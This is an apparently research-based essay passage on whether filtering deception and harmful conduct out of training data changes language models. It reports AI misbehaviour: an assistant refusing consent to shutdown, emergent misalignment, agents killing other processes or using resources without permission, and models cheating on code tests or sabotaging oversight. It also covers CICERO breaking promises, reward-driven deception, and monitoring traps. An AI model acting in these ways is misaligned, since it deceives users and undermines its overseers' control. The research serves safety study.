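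Diaries, however, suggest that most people tell some lies. In *Lying in Everyday Life*, DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues (1996) asked 77 students and 70 community members to record every lie they told for a week, except for answering "fine" to "How are you?" The students averaged about two lies a day and the community members about one. Only one student and six community members reported no lies.

Part of the difference comes from the length of time each study covered. Someone who lies twice a week will report no lies on most days, so a one-day survey makes lying look more concentrated than it is. Serota and colleagues went back to the students' diaries and found that the seven most frequent liars, about 9% of the group, had told 26% of the lies. They treat this as the same pattern, but it is much less concentrated than 5% of people telling half the lies.

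Longer records still suggest that lying really is concentrated in a few people. When 632 people reported their lies over 91 days, most lied infrequently and a few told most of the lies. Almost nine in ten of the lies were white lies, which few developers would try hard to remove.

People may also lie about how much they lie. Serota and Levine (2014) respond by citing Halevy, Shalvi and Verschuere, who compared people's own reports with other measures of lying and found support for the reports. Frequent liars seem to be people whose text a developer would want to remove. Kashy and DePaulo (1996), in *Who Lies?*, gave the diary-keepers personality tests and found that those who told more lies were more manipulative. They were also more sociable, so removing their text might also remove some friendly conversation from a corpus.

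If people lied in text as they do in life, and all wrote the same amount, deleting everything written by the 5.3% in the survey would remove half of the lies, while deleting everything written by the seven students would remove only about a quarter.

Conflict between online communities looks even more concentrated than lying. *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web* (2018) covers 36,000 communities on the discussion site Reddit and looks for cases where hostility in one community leads its members to comment in another. Less than 1% of the communities started 74% of these conflicts. A developer could easily block a few hundred communities.

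However, this is a share of conflicts started, so it doesn't measure how much of Reddit's abusive text those communities wrote. Members who attacked another community also left their comments on that community's pages, so a developer who blocked only the communities that start conflicts would keep those comments.

Removing the attackers' accounts would solve that problem, but it would also delete their acceptable posts in other communities. *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* (2018) identifies conflicts by looking for people who behave acceptably in one community and antisocially in another. It also found that communities returned the hostility in 77% of conflicts, and that large communities were involved in many conflicts, most of them minor.

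### When removing authors works

With a more skewed distribution, source filtering does much better. All the rates in this table are illustrative.

| Hostile authors' share of the text | Their rate of harmful passages | Everyone else's rate | Harmful passages left after removing hostile authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 80% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.05% | 9% |
| 5% | 50% | 2% | 43% |
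| 5% | 50% | 0.05% | 2% |

Deleting 1% of the text would remove nine-tenths of the harm only if ordinary authors wrote no more than about one harmful passage in 1,800. People on a gardening forum may well stay within that limit, but a novelist could write only about one harmful passage in nine novels.

The evidence about liars and Reddit users no longer helps here, because it concerns what people do themselves. If the honest woman who invented Harlan spent a day writing his lies, Serota's survey would still count her as having told none that day. Frequent liars may be no more likely than anyone else to write about liars.

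Suppose, again for illustration, that a quarter of the harmful passages in a corpus are the writer's own conduct and three-quarters are depicted. Own conduct is as concentrated as lying in the survey, while depicted conduct is spread evenly over all authors. Deleting the worst 5.3% of authors then removes half of the first kind but only 5.3% of the second:

(0.25 × 0.50) + (0.75 × 0.053) = 0.165

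About 84% of the harmful passages remain. Source filtering therefore suits a corpus of messages and forum posts much better than one of books.

### Removing documents

A developer who wants to remove depicted conduct has to look at the text as well as its author. The simplest rule is to delete every document that has at least one harmful passage. Assume that the filter never makes a mistake, and that each passage has a probability p of being harmful, whatever the other passages are like. A document of n passages survives only if all n are harmless, so the filter deletes a share of

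1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at an illustrative 2%, the result depends almost entirely on length.

| Document | Passages | Share deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | 1 | 2% |
| Long magazine article | 10 | 18% |
| Novella | 50 | 64% |
| Novel | 200 | 98% |

This filter deletes nearly every novel even though it makes no errors. If half of a corpus's words were in one-passage web pages and half in novels, the filter would delete about half of the corpus to remove 2% of the passages.

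The 98% figure is too high for real novels, because harmful passages cluster. If one page of a novel describes a beating, the next page probably does too. Suppose harmful passages always came in runs of four. A novel of 200 passages would then behave like 50 independent blocks, and the filter would delete 64% of novels.

Harmful passages are also more common in some books than in others. If half of all novels had none and the other half had them at a rate of 4%, the average would still be 2%, but the filter would delete only the second half. At the extreme, all the harmful passages could be in a few books that contain nothing else, and the filter would delete only those.

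Fiction is probably nowhere near that extreme, because so many plots start with one person wronging another. Even a comedy of manners usually has a character who hides an engagement or flatters a rich aunt.

Real filters also make mistakes, and they are more likely to make at least one in a long document. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 5% of harmless passages (again an illustrative rate) and its errors are independent. A 200-passage novel with nothing harmful in it would have a 0.95²⁰⁰ chance, or about 1 in 28,000, of passing without a flag, so no developer could use a rule that strict on books.

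A subject can be spread thinly across many documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of models trained on educational web pages. By their classifier's count, about 23% of the pages had no medical tokens, so deleting every page with any would have removed roughly three-quarters of the corpus.

They instead used a second classifier that judged whole pages and picked out 18% of them. Only half of the tokens on those pages were medical, so deleting the pages would remove as much other text as medical text. It would also leave behind the medical remarks on pages about something else.

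The same trade-off applies to deception. A developer could spare most novels by deleting only documents that are, say, more than a tenth harmful. That would remove a forum where fraudsters trade scripts but keep the novel with four harmful passages, so the developer would again be accepting most depictions of harmful conduct.

### Removing passages

Cutting only the harmful passages avoids deleting a whole book because of four pages. The main drawback is filtering errors. Suppose a corpus has 10 billion passages, or about 5 trillion words, and 2% of the passages are harmful. The filter catches 90% of the harmful passages (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). All three rates are illustrative.

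- Of the 200 million harmful passages, it cuts 180 million and misses 20 million.
- Of the 9.8 billion harmless passages, it wrongly cuts 490 million.

The filter cuts 670 million passages, or 6.7% of the corpus. Only about 27% of them are harmful, even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, because the corpus has 49 harmless passages for every harmful one. The table compares this filter with a more cautious one and a more aggressive one, again at illustrative rates.

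| Recall | False-alarm rate | Corpus cut | Share of the cut text that is harmful | Harmful passages left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 2.2% | 55% | 80 million |
| 90% | 5% | 6.7% | 27% | 20 million |
| 99% | 20% | 21.6% | 9% | 2 million |

At the middle setting, the filter removes nine-tenths of the harmful passages and reduces their share of the remaining text to about 0.2%. But the 20 million harmful passages it misses still come to about 10 billion words, roughly as much text as all the court opinions in *Pile of Law*, and a model could learn a great deal about lying from them.

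Classifiers recognise a stabbing much more easily than a manipulative hint, so polite manipulation like Iago's would be overrepresented in those 20 million remaining passages. A recall of 90% at this false-alarm rate is probably optimistic for manipulation alone.

### What the gaps do to a book

In a 200-passage novel with four harmful passages, the middle filter would cut about 13 passages on average, nine or ten of them by mistake. The book would lose about 6,700 words. A reader could probably still follow the story if the cut passages were incidental, such as descriptions of the weather.

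The filter is likely to remove some passages by mistake because they resemble harmful ones, such as a chapter where a detective explains how the forger did it, or a quarrel in which a wife tells her husband what he has been doing to her. It would then remove the exposure of the crime along with the crime, and that exposure is much of what makes a novel safer than a manual.

This filter could make *Othello* worse as training data. It would be more likely to remove the passage in which Iago describes Cassio's dream and Othello cries out for revenge than the polite hints before it. A model would then train on Iago's early hints and the later murder, but not on the part where his purpose becomes obvious.

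The part of the judgment in *USA v. Holmes* about investors is short enough to fit into two or three passages. If those were cut, a model trained on the rest could learn that Holmes was a fraudster but not which statements were false.

The developer also has to decide what to do with the text on either side of a cut. Joining the two sides trains the model to treat the later text as the natural continuation of the earlier text. In a novel, a woman might trust her brother-in-law in one sentence and be penniless in the next. A marker in the gap would at least show that something is missing, though it would not help the model infer what.

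### Masking single tokens

The smallest cut is a single token. In loss masking, a developer leaves the text whole but stops certain tokens from counting towards the loss:

L = −Σ m_t log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

This is the ordinary loss with a switch, m_t, that is 0 for a masked token and 1 for any other. To mask Harlan's lie, the developer would set m_t to 0 for every token in "Your brother asked me to keep the money safe for you." The sentence would stay in the text only as context.

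In theory, this could save a lot of text. Suppose, again for illustration, that the deceiver's own words take up 60 of the 500 words in each harmful passage. A perfect filter of this kind would mask 240 words of the novel, while a perfect passage filter would cut 2,000 and the document filter would delete all 100,000.

Rathi and Radford tested two versions of this on medicine, loss masking and what they call removal. Removal also masks the loss, but it replaces each medical token with a placeholder so the model never processes the original word. Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent but may let the model learn something about the masked words from their context. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

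First they needed to label the tokens. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, and picked out 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of these, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. This let them catch the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. Running the autoencoder on an entire corpus would have taken too much compute, so they trained a smaller classifier on its labels. Because "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program, the classifier uses the text on both sides of a token. It reached an F1 of 0.89 on web pages.

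The filter greatly weakened the models' medical knowledge. On medical text, the largest model trained with token removal did no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Asked how adults usually get botulism, a model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The models did slightly worse in biology, but their scores in other subjects did not noticeably fall.

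These models were small, with at most 1.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Rathi and Radford point out that much larger models might learn more from the few examples a filter misses. They tested filtering only on medicine, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, but expect the results would probably extend to filtering meant to shape a model's character and its tendency to misbehave.

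Two of their other findings support that hope. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents made only slightly worse token filters than those trained on token labels, so a developer would not need people to mark every deceptive word. An inaccurate classifier could still filter effectively if the developer set it to remove far more text than necessary and trained a large enough model on the rest, although removing the extra text made models worse at everything.

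### Why a lie is harder to mask than a catheter

Medical text is easier to filter out because medicine has so much vocabulary of its own. "Catheter", for example, is a medical word almost everywhere it appears. Deception uses ordinary words such as "safe", "for" and "you", and a model that never trained on them would be useless.

Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer other questions. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one. They think this is because it only had to distinguish tokens it had trained on from tokens it had not. They contrast this with toxicity, where a filtered model will have seen the same words in harmless contexts. Deception is more like toxicity in this respect.

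The burning letter that shows Harlan is lying is in the same sentence as the lie, so a classifier that reads the text on both sides could use it. But a deceptive plan can run through a whole book. Iago advises Cassio to ask Desdemona for help, which would be sensible advice from anyone else, but his reasons for giving it are in other speeches. Rathi and Radford's classifier processed at most 1,024 tokens at a time, which is enough to recognise a medical term like "catheter" but too few to follow the plot of a play.

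Even with a classifier that could accurately interpret the whole play, the developer would face a difficult choice about which words to mask. Masking only Iago's false statements would leave most of his method intact, because he relies heavily on questions, true statements and repeating Othello's own words. Masking everything he says to Othello would stop the model from training to produce those lines. But the model would still train on Othello's replies with Iago's lines in context, so it would learn how a well-timed hint affects a jealous man. Replacing Iago's lines with placeholders would prevent that, but the text would no longer show what drives Othello into a rage.

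Some deceptions work by omission, so they contain no words to mask. A seller who knows a house has termites can mislead a buyer by saying only true things about the garden.

Errors also matter more when the target text is rare. If 2% of passages are harmful and the deceiver's words make up 60 of the 500 words in each, only 0.24% of tokens need masking. A token filter with the same illustrative error rates as the passage filter (90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate) would mask 5.2% of all tokens, and only about 4% of those would be the right ones. A token filter for deception would therefore need a far lower false-alarm rate than the passage filter to be worth using, although identifying deceptive words is harder than identifying harmful passages.

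Wrongly masking a token does less damage than wrongly cutting it, because a masked token stays in the text as context, so a developer could reasonably tolerate more false alarms with masking. Masking would still be an odd way to train a model to talk to people, since many of the wrongly masked tokens would come from reassurances, excuses and offers of help.

### What the Bowdlers took out of Shakespeare

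People were editing harmful words out of good books long before language models existed. When Thomas and Henrietta Bowdler were children in eighteenth-century England, their father used to read Shakespeare aloud to the family. He left out or changed anything he thought unsuitable, so smoothly that his listeners never suspected it. His children later decided to do the same in print, for families whose fathers were less skilful at it.

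Henrietta, known as Harriet, did most of the work on the first *Family Shakespeare*, which appeared anonymously in 1807. It had 20 plays, including *Othello*, *Macbeth*, *King Lear* and *Richard III*, and she cut about 10% of the text. Most of what she cut was sexual or referred to Roman Catholicism, but she also dropped some scenes she found dull. In 1818 Thomas published an edition of 36 plays. He restored the scenes she had found dull and promised on the title page to leave out only words "which cannot with propriety be read in a family".

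Thomas Bowdler mostly cut or replaced individual words and phrases, mainly sexual or blasphemous ones. In *Romeo and Juliet*, he cut "bawdy" from "the bawdy hand of the dial". In *Hamlet*, he changed Hamlet's "For God's love" to "For Heaven's love". In the first scene of his *Othello*, Iago no longer shouts about an old black ram, and he tells Desdemona's father that she and Othello "are now together" instead of "making the beast with two backs".

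In Bowdler's edition of *Othello*, Iago still tries to turn a father against his daughter and her husband, but in politer language. The clearest example of this method is in *Titus Andronicus*, where Aaron urges two brothers to rape Lavinia. Bowdler left the plan intact and removed only some of the words that name the crime. He cut "serve your lust" and had Aaron tell the brothers to "revel with Lavinia", but he kept the advice to strike where heaven can't see them.

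These edits are closer to a word list than to a filter for harmful conduct. The Bowdlers wanted a Shakespeare that a family could hear without embarrassment, so they could keep Macbeth's murder of his guest. Because they cut mostly words and short speeches, the plots still made sense.

Thomas had trouble cutting material that was part of the plot. He found the indecency in *Measure for Measure* so bound up with the story that his 1818 edition reprinted a version the actor John Philip Kemble had prepared for the stage. He produced his own two years later. In *Othello*, he could cut Iago's obscenities but not the accusation of adultery, because removing it would mean, he wrote in his preface, "destroying the tragedy". He decided that the play's warning justified keeping some indecency. If a family still found the play unsuitable, he advised moving it "from the parlour to the cabinet", where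 adults could read it in private.

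## What models trained on filtered text lost and kept

Researchers measure a filter's effect by training one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one, then giving both the same tests. The main published experiments removed toxic language or dangerous science, not deception or cruelty, but they still show what a model can't do without the relevant text and what it still learns.

### Toxic language and books

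In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of two collections, C4 and the Pile. The Pile mixes web pages with books, research papers, legal texts and computer code. The models are small and old, so comparisons between them are more useful than their individual scores.

For one comparison, they scored C4's documents with Perspective and removed those above a threshold. The table compares the resulting models with a model trained on all the documents, using question-answering tests unrelated to toxicity.

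| Toxicity score above which documents went | Text left | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

The models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic language but were also the worst at recognising it. Longpre and colleagues then reversed the filter, removing the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores. Question answering improved by 1.7%, and models trained with a reversed filter were the best at recognising toxicity on every test.

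The strictest filter removed 39% of the text, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the lower scores may come from training on less text. Training a model on a random 61% of C4 would help to settle this. Their quality filter, which kept documents that resembled Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites, gives a partial answer. Even when it removed more than half of C4, question answering was 0.7% better than with no filter, so a model can do well on less text, at least when the missing text is the least useful part.

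Of all the source types in the Pile, books had the highest toxicity scores, which Longpre and colleagues attributed to strong language and erotic subjects. Books also had some of the highest quality scores, though this is partly circular, because the quality classifier was trained with books as examples of good text. The next table shows what happened when the researchers removed one source type at a time.

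| Source removed | Share of the Pile | Question answering | Recognising toxicity | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 7% | −2.7 | −1.3 | −6.2 |
| OpenWeb (selected web pages) | 7% | −1.4 | −1.5 | −5.2 |
| Legal texts | 9% | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| Academic papers | 13% | +0.2 | 0.0 | −1.2 |

Removing books hurt question answering as much as the strictest toxicity filter did, although books were only 7% of the text. Academic papers make up nearly twice as much of the Pile, and removing them did not hurt it, so the amount of text removed can't explain the loss. Longpre and colleagues suspect that books and varied web pages help because they cover so many topics.

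Scores on common-sense questions fell by 6.5% when models were trained without books and by 5.8% when they were trained without computer code. The similar drops make this test weak evidence that novels teach a model about people.

### Adding abuse to make a model easier to control

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text to the training data instead of removing it. They trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum that they treat as almost completely toxic. The share of 4chan text ranged from none to 25%. Every model had the same clean text, so the results could not come from losing some of it, as they could in the earlier study.

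The more 4chan text a model trained on, the more toxic its output became and the better it recognised toxicity. Li and colleagues then steered the models away from toxicity by finding the 30 components of each model whose activity best distinguished toxic text from harmless text, and shifting that activity in the harmless direction while the model was writing. With steering, the models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than the one trained on none. Beyond a certain amount, more 4chan text made even the steered models worse. Li and colleagues advise against training data that is 25% 4chan text, a share they call exaggerated.

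Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of a model's internal activity, so moving along that direction makes the output more or less toxic, for example. A model has more concepts than dimensions to put them in, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap of concept i, which they call its entanglement, as

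E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, taken over every other concept j

Each v is a vector of length 1. The measure is 0 if the concept is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it shares a direction with one of them. If toxicity nearly shared a direction with informal speech, pushing a model away from toxicity would also make it stiff and formal, so a developer could not push very hard.

Li and colleagues think this happens to rare concepts, which the model has to fit in around common ones. They tested the idea on a tiny model that had to store 12 patterns in four dimensions. When some of the patterns were rare in the training data, they were more entangled than the rest, and the difference shrank as the researchers added more examples of them.

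The researchers could not measure entanglement directly in the larger models, so they trained simple classifiers to detect toxic sentences from the models' internal activity. On average, the classifiers were only about one percentage point more accurate on the model trained with 25% 4chan text than on the one trained with none. But the model trained with 4chan text had more components that distinguished toxic text very well, and steering depends on those components.

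If deception works the same way, a developer who wants to detect or suppress lying inside a model should want the model to have a clear concept of lying, and it needs examples to learn one. The experiment doesn't show what kind of examples it needs. Li and colleagues used 4chan posts, in which the writers are being abusive themselves. Court opinions that quote abuse and novels that depict it might teach the same concept with less effect on how the model talks, but the experiment didn't test them.

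### Removing dangerous science

Filtering has worked much better at removing scientific knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology related to weapons. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, far more than in the toxicity experiments.

They used a language model to list technical terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main corpus and 9% of the text for the final stage of pretraining. A milder version sent the flagged documents in that final stage to a classifier, which restored about half of them. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so filtering did not reduce the amount of training.

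Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right on the standard multiple-choice test for this kind of biology, so a model can get many answers right without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a second format in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and their scores on other subjects showed no clear drop.

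The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology for 10,000 steps, and the filtered models resisted this better than models that had only been given safety training after their initial training. One such safety method scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful topics. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid its effect but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

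However, the filtered models could still use the information when somebody gave it to them. When given the summary of a relevant research paper, they answered questions about it well.

Anthropic reported a smaller effect in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of what the model knew beyond guessing:

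(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

Scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly. The unfiltered model had little knowledge to begin with, so the result is hard to compare with that of O'Brien and colleagues.

Chen and colleagues also found that a good score on a classifier test doesn't guarantee a good filter. Their best classifier, a large model with written instructions, had an F1 of 0.96 on documents they had generated for the test with two versions of the same model. But when they used it as a second check on real documents, the model trained on the filtered data knew slightly more about weapons than one trained with no filter. They suspect that the real documents were too unlike the generated ones. A classifier for manipulation would face the same risk, especially if it learned from film scripts.

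### Facts, skills and tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues note that their success conflicts with earlier work. *Safety Pretraining* and Li and colleagues both reported cases where removing harmful text made it harder to keep a model from behaving badly, and suggested that a model sometimes needs to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues propose that this is true of propensities, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, but not of precise knowledge.

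They call this speculation, but the reasoning is plausible. Only a few documents describe the mutations that let a virus spread through the air, and a model can't infer them from the rest of the corpus. A model needs no such information to be rude, only a few insults and some descriptions of quarrels in its training data.

The toxicity results narrow this hypothesis somewhat. The models that Longpre and colleagues trained on filtered text did produce less toxic language, so filtering can change what a pretrained model tends to do. But the change does not seem durable. When O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models from *Safety Pretraining*, the models did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones, and a prompt full of bad examples could still make them behave badly.

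Some knowledge of deception is factual, such as how Theranos faked its demonstrations or how a fraudster makes a call appear to come from a bank. Relatively few documents explain such methods, so filtering could probably remove this knowledge much as it removed the biology.

Iago deceives Othello mostly by keeping track of what Othello believes and choosing each remark for its effect. A model can learn this skill from honest text, because a teacher also has to guess what a pupil has misunderstood, and a friend planning a surprise party has to think about what the guest of honour might notice. A model that can explain why someone expects something can also work out how to make them expect it. To remove that skill, a developer would have to remove most of what people have written about each other.

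Manipulation also requires little outside information. The filtered biology model needs someone to give it a research paper, but a manipulator's victim usually tells him what he needs to know. Othello, for example, tells Iago that an honest friend's hesitation frightens him.

Whether a model uses this skill on its users depends on its tendencies, which, under this hypothesis, filtering changes least. But the evidence for the hypothesis comes from experiments on toxicity and harmful requests, and none of these experiments removed deception from the training data and then measured lying. Chen and colleagues mention deception only as a subject for future filters.

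A model can also have a concept that it rarely applies. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) gave an instruction-tuned model from Google's Gemma family a story about an insurance employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers. In some versions he reports them and in others he keeps quiet. In an earlier study, 8.5% to 16.3% of people's explanations of his behaviour, depending on the version, mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues. Only 0% to 1% of the model's explanations did. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave him a grudge, the model's figure rose to between 55% and 93%.

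The model clearly understood malice but seldom suspected it without being given a reason. The experiment did not test filtering, and the people may have been too cynical, but filtering out accounts of malice could make such a model even less likely to suspect a controlling husband.

### Tracing a plea for survival to its sources

Instead of removing text and retraining, researchers can start with something a model wrote and estimate which documents made it more likely. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates how much the probability of an answer would change if a particular document z had slightly more weight in training:

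influence of z = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here L(z) is the model's loss on the document, and ∇L(z) shows how training on it would shift the model's parameters. The gradient ∇f shows how a shift in the parameters would change f, the log probability of the answer. H describes how sharply the loss on the whole corpus rises as the parameters move, so multiplying by H⁻¹ reduces shifts that would make the model worse at predicting the rest of the corpus.

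A user told an early version of Anthropic's assistant that an experiment was over and asked it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refused, saying that it enjoyed living and learning. The most influential text that Grosse and colleagues found for this answer was a passage of science fiction in which a ship's computer called Hal says he is sorry that the crew can't stay with him. In the second most influential text, a man dying of thirst in the desert watches a snake and wonders whether it will kill him first. Another influential text was a dialogue between the body parts of someone with several chronic illnesses.

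The most influential texts for a much smaller model only shared words with the answer. One was an article about whether an Israeli government had the right to "continue existing". The larger model seems to have connected texts by subject.

A filter for stories about rebellious computers would remove the story about Hal but keep the one about the man in the desert, who has nothing to do with AI and harms nobody. Removing every source of a plea for survival would mean cutting memoirs of illness, shipwreck stories and much else that nobody considers harmful. Grosse and colleagues also found that influence on typical answers was spread over many documents and that none dominated. They found no sign that the assistant had copied its answer from any of them.

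Other answers had narrower sources. When the assistant played a superintelligent machine planning to make as many paperclips as possible, the texts that most influenced its answer were almost all articles about the dangers of powerful AI, and many discussed that scenario. A filter could remove much of this material and still keep novels and memoirs.

Order also mattered. In tests with invented facts, a sentence that named a country's first president after mentioning the office strongly influenced the model's answer to a question in the same order. Reversing the sentence removed most of the effect. If this applies to stories, a scene where a trusting question leads to a lie should mainly affect what a model writes after a trusting question, whatever happens to the liar later. Grosse and colleagues warn that full training may overcome this dependence on order, since influence functions only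 estimate small changes around a finished model.

The evidence is also limited because the researchers searched only part of the corpus and probably missed more influential texts. They calculated influence on pretrained models, but the answer came from a post-trained assistant. Most importantly, they did not remove the text about Hal and retrain the model to see whether it would still object to being shut down.

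### Quotations from villains

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and their colleagues at OpenAI found a more direct link between bad characters and bad behaviour. They trained GPT-4o on thousands of wrong answers about a single subject, such as car maintenance, and the model then gave bad answers about other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when a narrow fault in the training data produces much broader misbehaviour.

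The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, the same kind of tool that Rathi and Radford used to label medical words, to find what had changed inside the model. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the thousand that had become most active and turned each one up or down. Turning up the most important one made the original GPT-4o behave like a comic-book villain, and turning it down made the faulty models behave better. In ordinary text, this feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Several other important features responded to sarcasm, including sarcastic lines in fiction.

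Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, including bad ones. A character who gives bad advice about cars probably gives bad advice about money too. So when training rewards bad car advice, the easiest change is to make the whole character more active. This is the best evidence so far that Harlan's lines could affect how an assistant behaves, because the quotations resemble his lines and the feature controls what the model says to users.

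But removing Harlan wouldn't necessarily help. The quotations show when the feature is active, not which documents created it, and the texts used to interpret it came from a public collection that wasn't used to train the autoencoder. A model trained on text without villains might build a similar feature from angry forum posts. The model might also be harder to correct, if the account of entanglement is right. Training on just 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the faulty behaviour in a model that had learned to write insecure code.

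*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) disputes the idea that models trained on insecure code adopt a villain's character. In one test, normal models answered a questionnaire about moral values while playing eight nasty characters, including a vengeful prison guard. The characters cared little about kindness and fairness but sometimes gave top scores to loyalty, authority or purity. None of them matched the answers of the models trained on insecure code, which suggests that the training damaged the assistant's character rather than replacing it with one of these. Eight characters are too few to rule out a villain of some other kind, and a character played on request may differ from one that emerges in training.

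### Filtering the text used in later training

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether removing bad examples from later training prevents bad behaviour. They reached different answers.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) used synthetic records of AI agents doing tasks on a computer. In some of them, the agent shut down another agent's process or used resources without permission. A model trained on these records behaved worse in standard tests for scheming and similar misconduct. When the researchers removed the harmful actions, a model trained on the remaining text behaved just as badly. They conclude that the disposition of the model that wrote the records showed even in the harmless parts. Human authors may not leave traces of this kind, but the result is a warning for developers who train on text written by other models.

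*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) had more success filtering 1,000 ordinary chatbot conversations that had already passed a content check. It used a program that predicts what a model will learn from its training data, and removed whatever the program predicted would cause trouble. On a multiple-choice test, all four models showed the least added misalignment after training on data filtered this way, although a simpler classifier did equally well for one of them. Deleting half of the data at random was the worst option for three of the four, so the benefit did not come from having less text.

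This result is evidence against the strict claim that filtering can't affect tendencies at all. The results may differ because one team looked for visibly harmful actions to remove, while the other looked for text predicted to have a harmful effect. But both teams worked with small datasets in the last stages of training, and filtering a whole pretraining corpus may not have the same effect.

### Deception learned from reward

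Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This can teach a model to deceive even if nobody shows it examples of deception.

Suppose a model that has never trained on a lie is selling the plumber's van, with a reward for every dollar above his $8,000 minimum. A buyer asks for the lowest price. The van sells for about $8,200 when the model answers $8,000, and for $9,000 when it happens to say that it can't go below $9,000. Training strengthens the second answer because it earns more reward. The filtered corpus would already contain that sentence, since sellers whose minimum really is $9,000 say the same thing.

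CICERO, Meta's Diplomacy program, is a partial test of this idea. Its developers wanted it to be largely honest and trained it partly on messages they judged truthful. Yet in one game, playing France, it agreed with Germany to attack England and then promised to protect England. Part of the program searched for good moves, and in Diplomacy a good move often involves breaking a promise. But CICERO had also trained on ordinary human games and text, which contain plenty of deception.

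El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. As the models got better at winning over these audiences, their output became less honest.

| Goal | Improvement | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Vote share | 4.9% | Disinformation, by 22.3%, and populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
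| Engagement | 7.5% | Disinformation, by 188.6%, and promotion of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

This happened even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. The largest figure is a relative increase, so the starting rate may have been low. These models had presumably trained on deceptive text too, so the experiment shows that rewards can strengthen deception, but not that they can create it in a model trained without such text.

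Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for giving inaccurate advice on a single subject, and it became broadly misaligned. It sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. A reward is a single number, so it can't describe a whole character. The researchers infer that the model may already have learned the bad character from existing text, and that the reward brought it out. If so, filtering might slow this kind of learning. But it would not remove the incentive to lie about the van, which exists even if the model has never learned a bad character.

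They also trained models to cheat on coding problems. This made the models more deceptive and more likely to sabotage human oversight, but not broadly malicious.

### Whether ignorance of deception could last

Even if the filter were perfect, a capable model could still work out deception from a reward or from what users tell it. A model that is better than people at science would almost certainly notice that false statements can be useful. Developers may also want a model to look for deception in other AI systems, which requires it to understand deception.

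Supporters of filtering can accept all this, because they don't need the model to stay ignorant of deception. They worry that a corpus full of stories about deceitful machines may make a model more likely to deceive. A model trained on more mathematics than code can know what code is and still be more inclined towards mathematics. Similarly, a model could learn about deception later and still be less inclined to use it.

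This reply avoids the objection about ignorance, but the case for filtering then depends on changing a model's tendencies, where the evidence is weakest. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that filtering out discussion of AI added only marginal gains once positive text about AI had been added, and that the gains shrank after post-training. It is also unclear whether a model that starts out slightly more honest would stay that way through long training on rewards that favour deception.

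However, some knowledge that would help a model deceive its developers is precise enough to filter. Rathi and Radford suggest removing text about how developers test and monitor models, including the traps they set to see whether a model misbehaves when it appears to be unmonitored. This knowledge is more like the virus mutations than Iago's skill, because a model could infer that such traps exist but would have much more trouble inferring the details of a particular one.

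## Keeping the text and changing how it is presented

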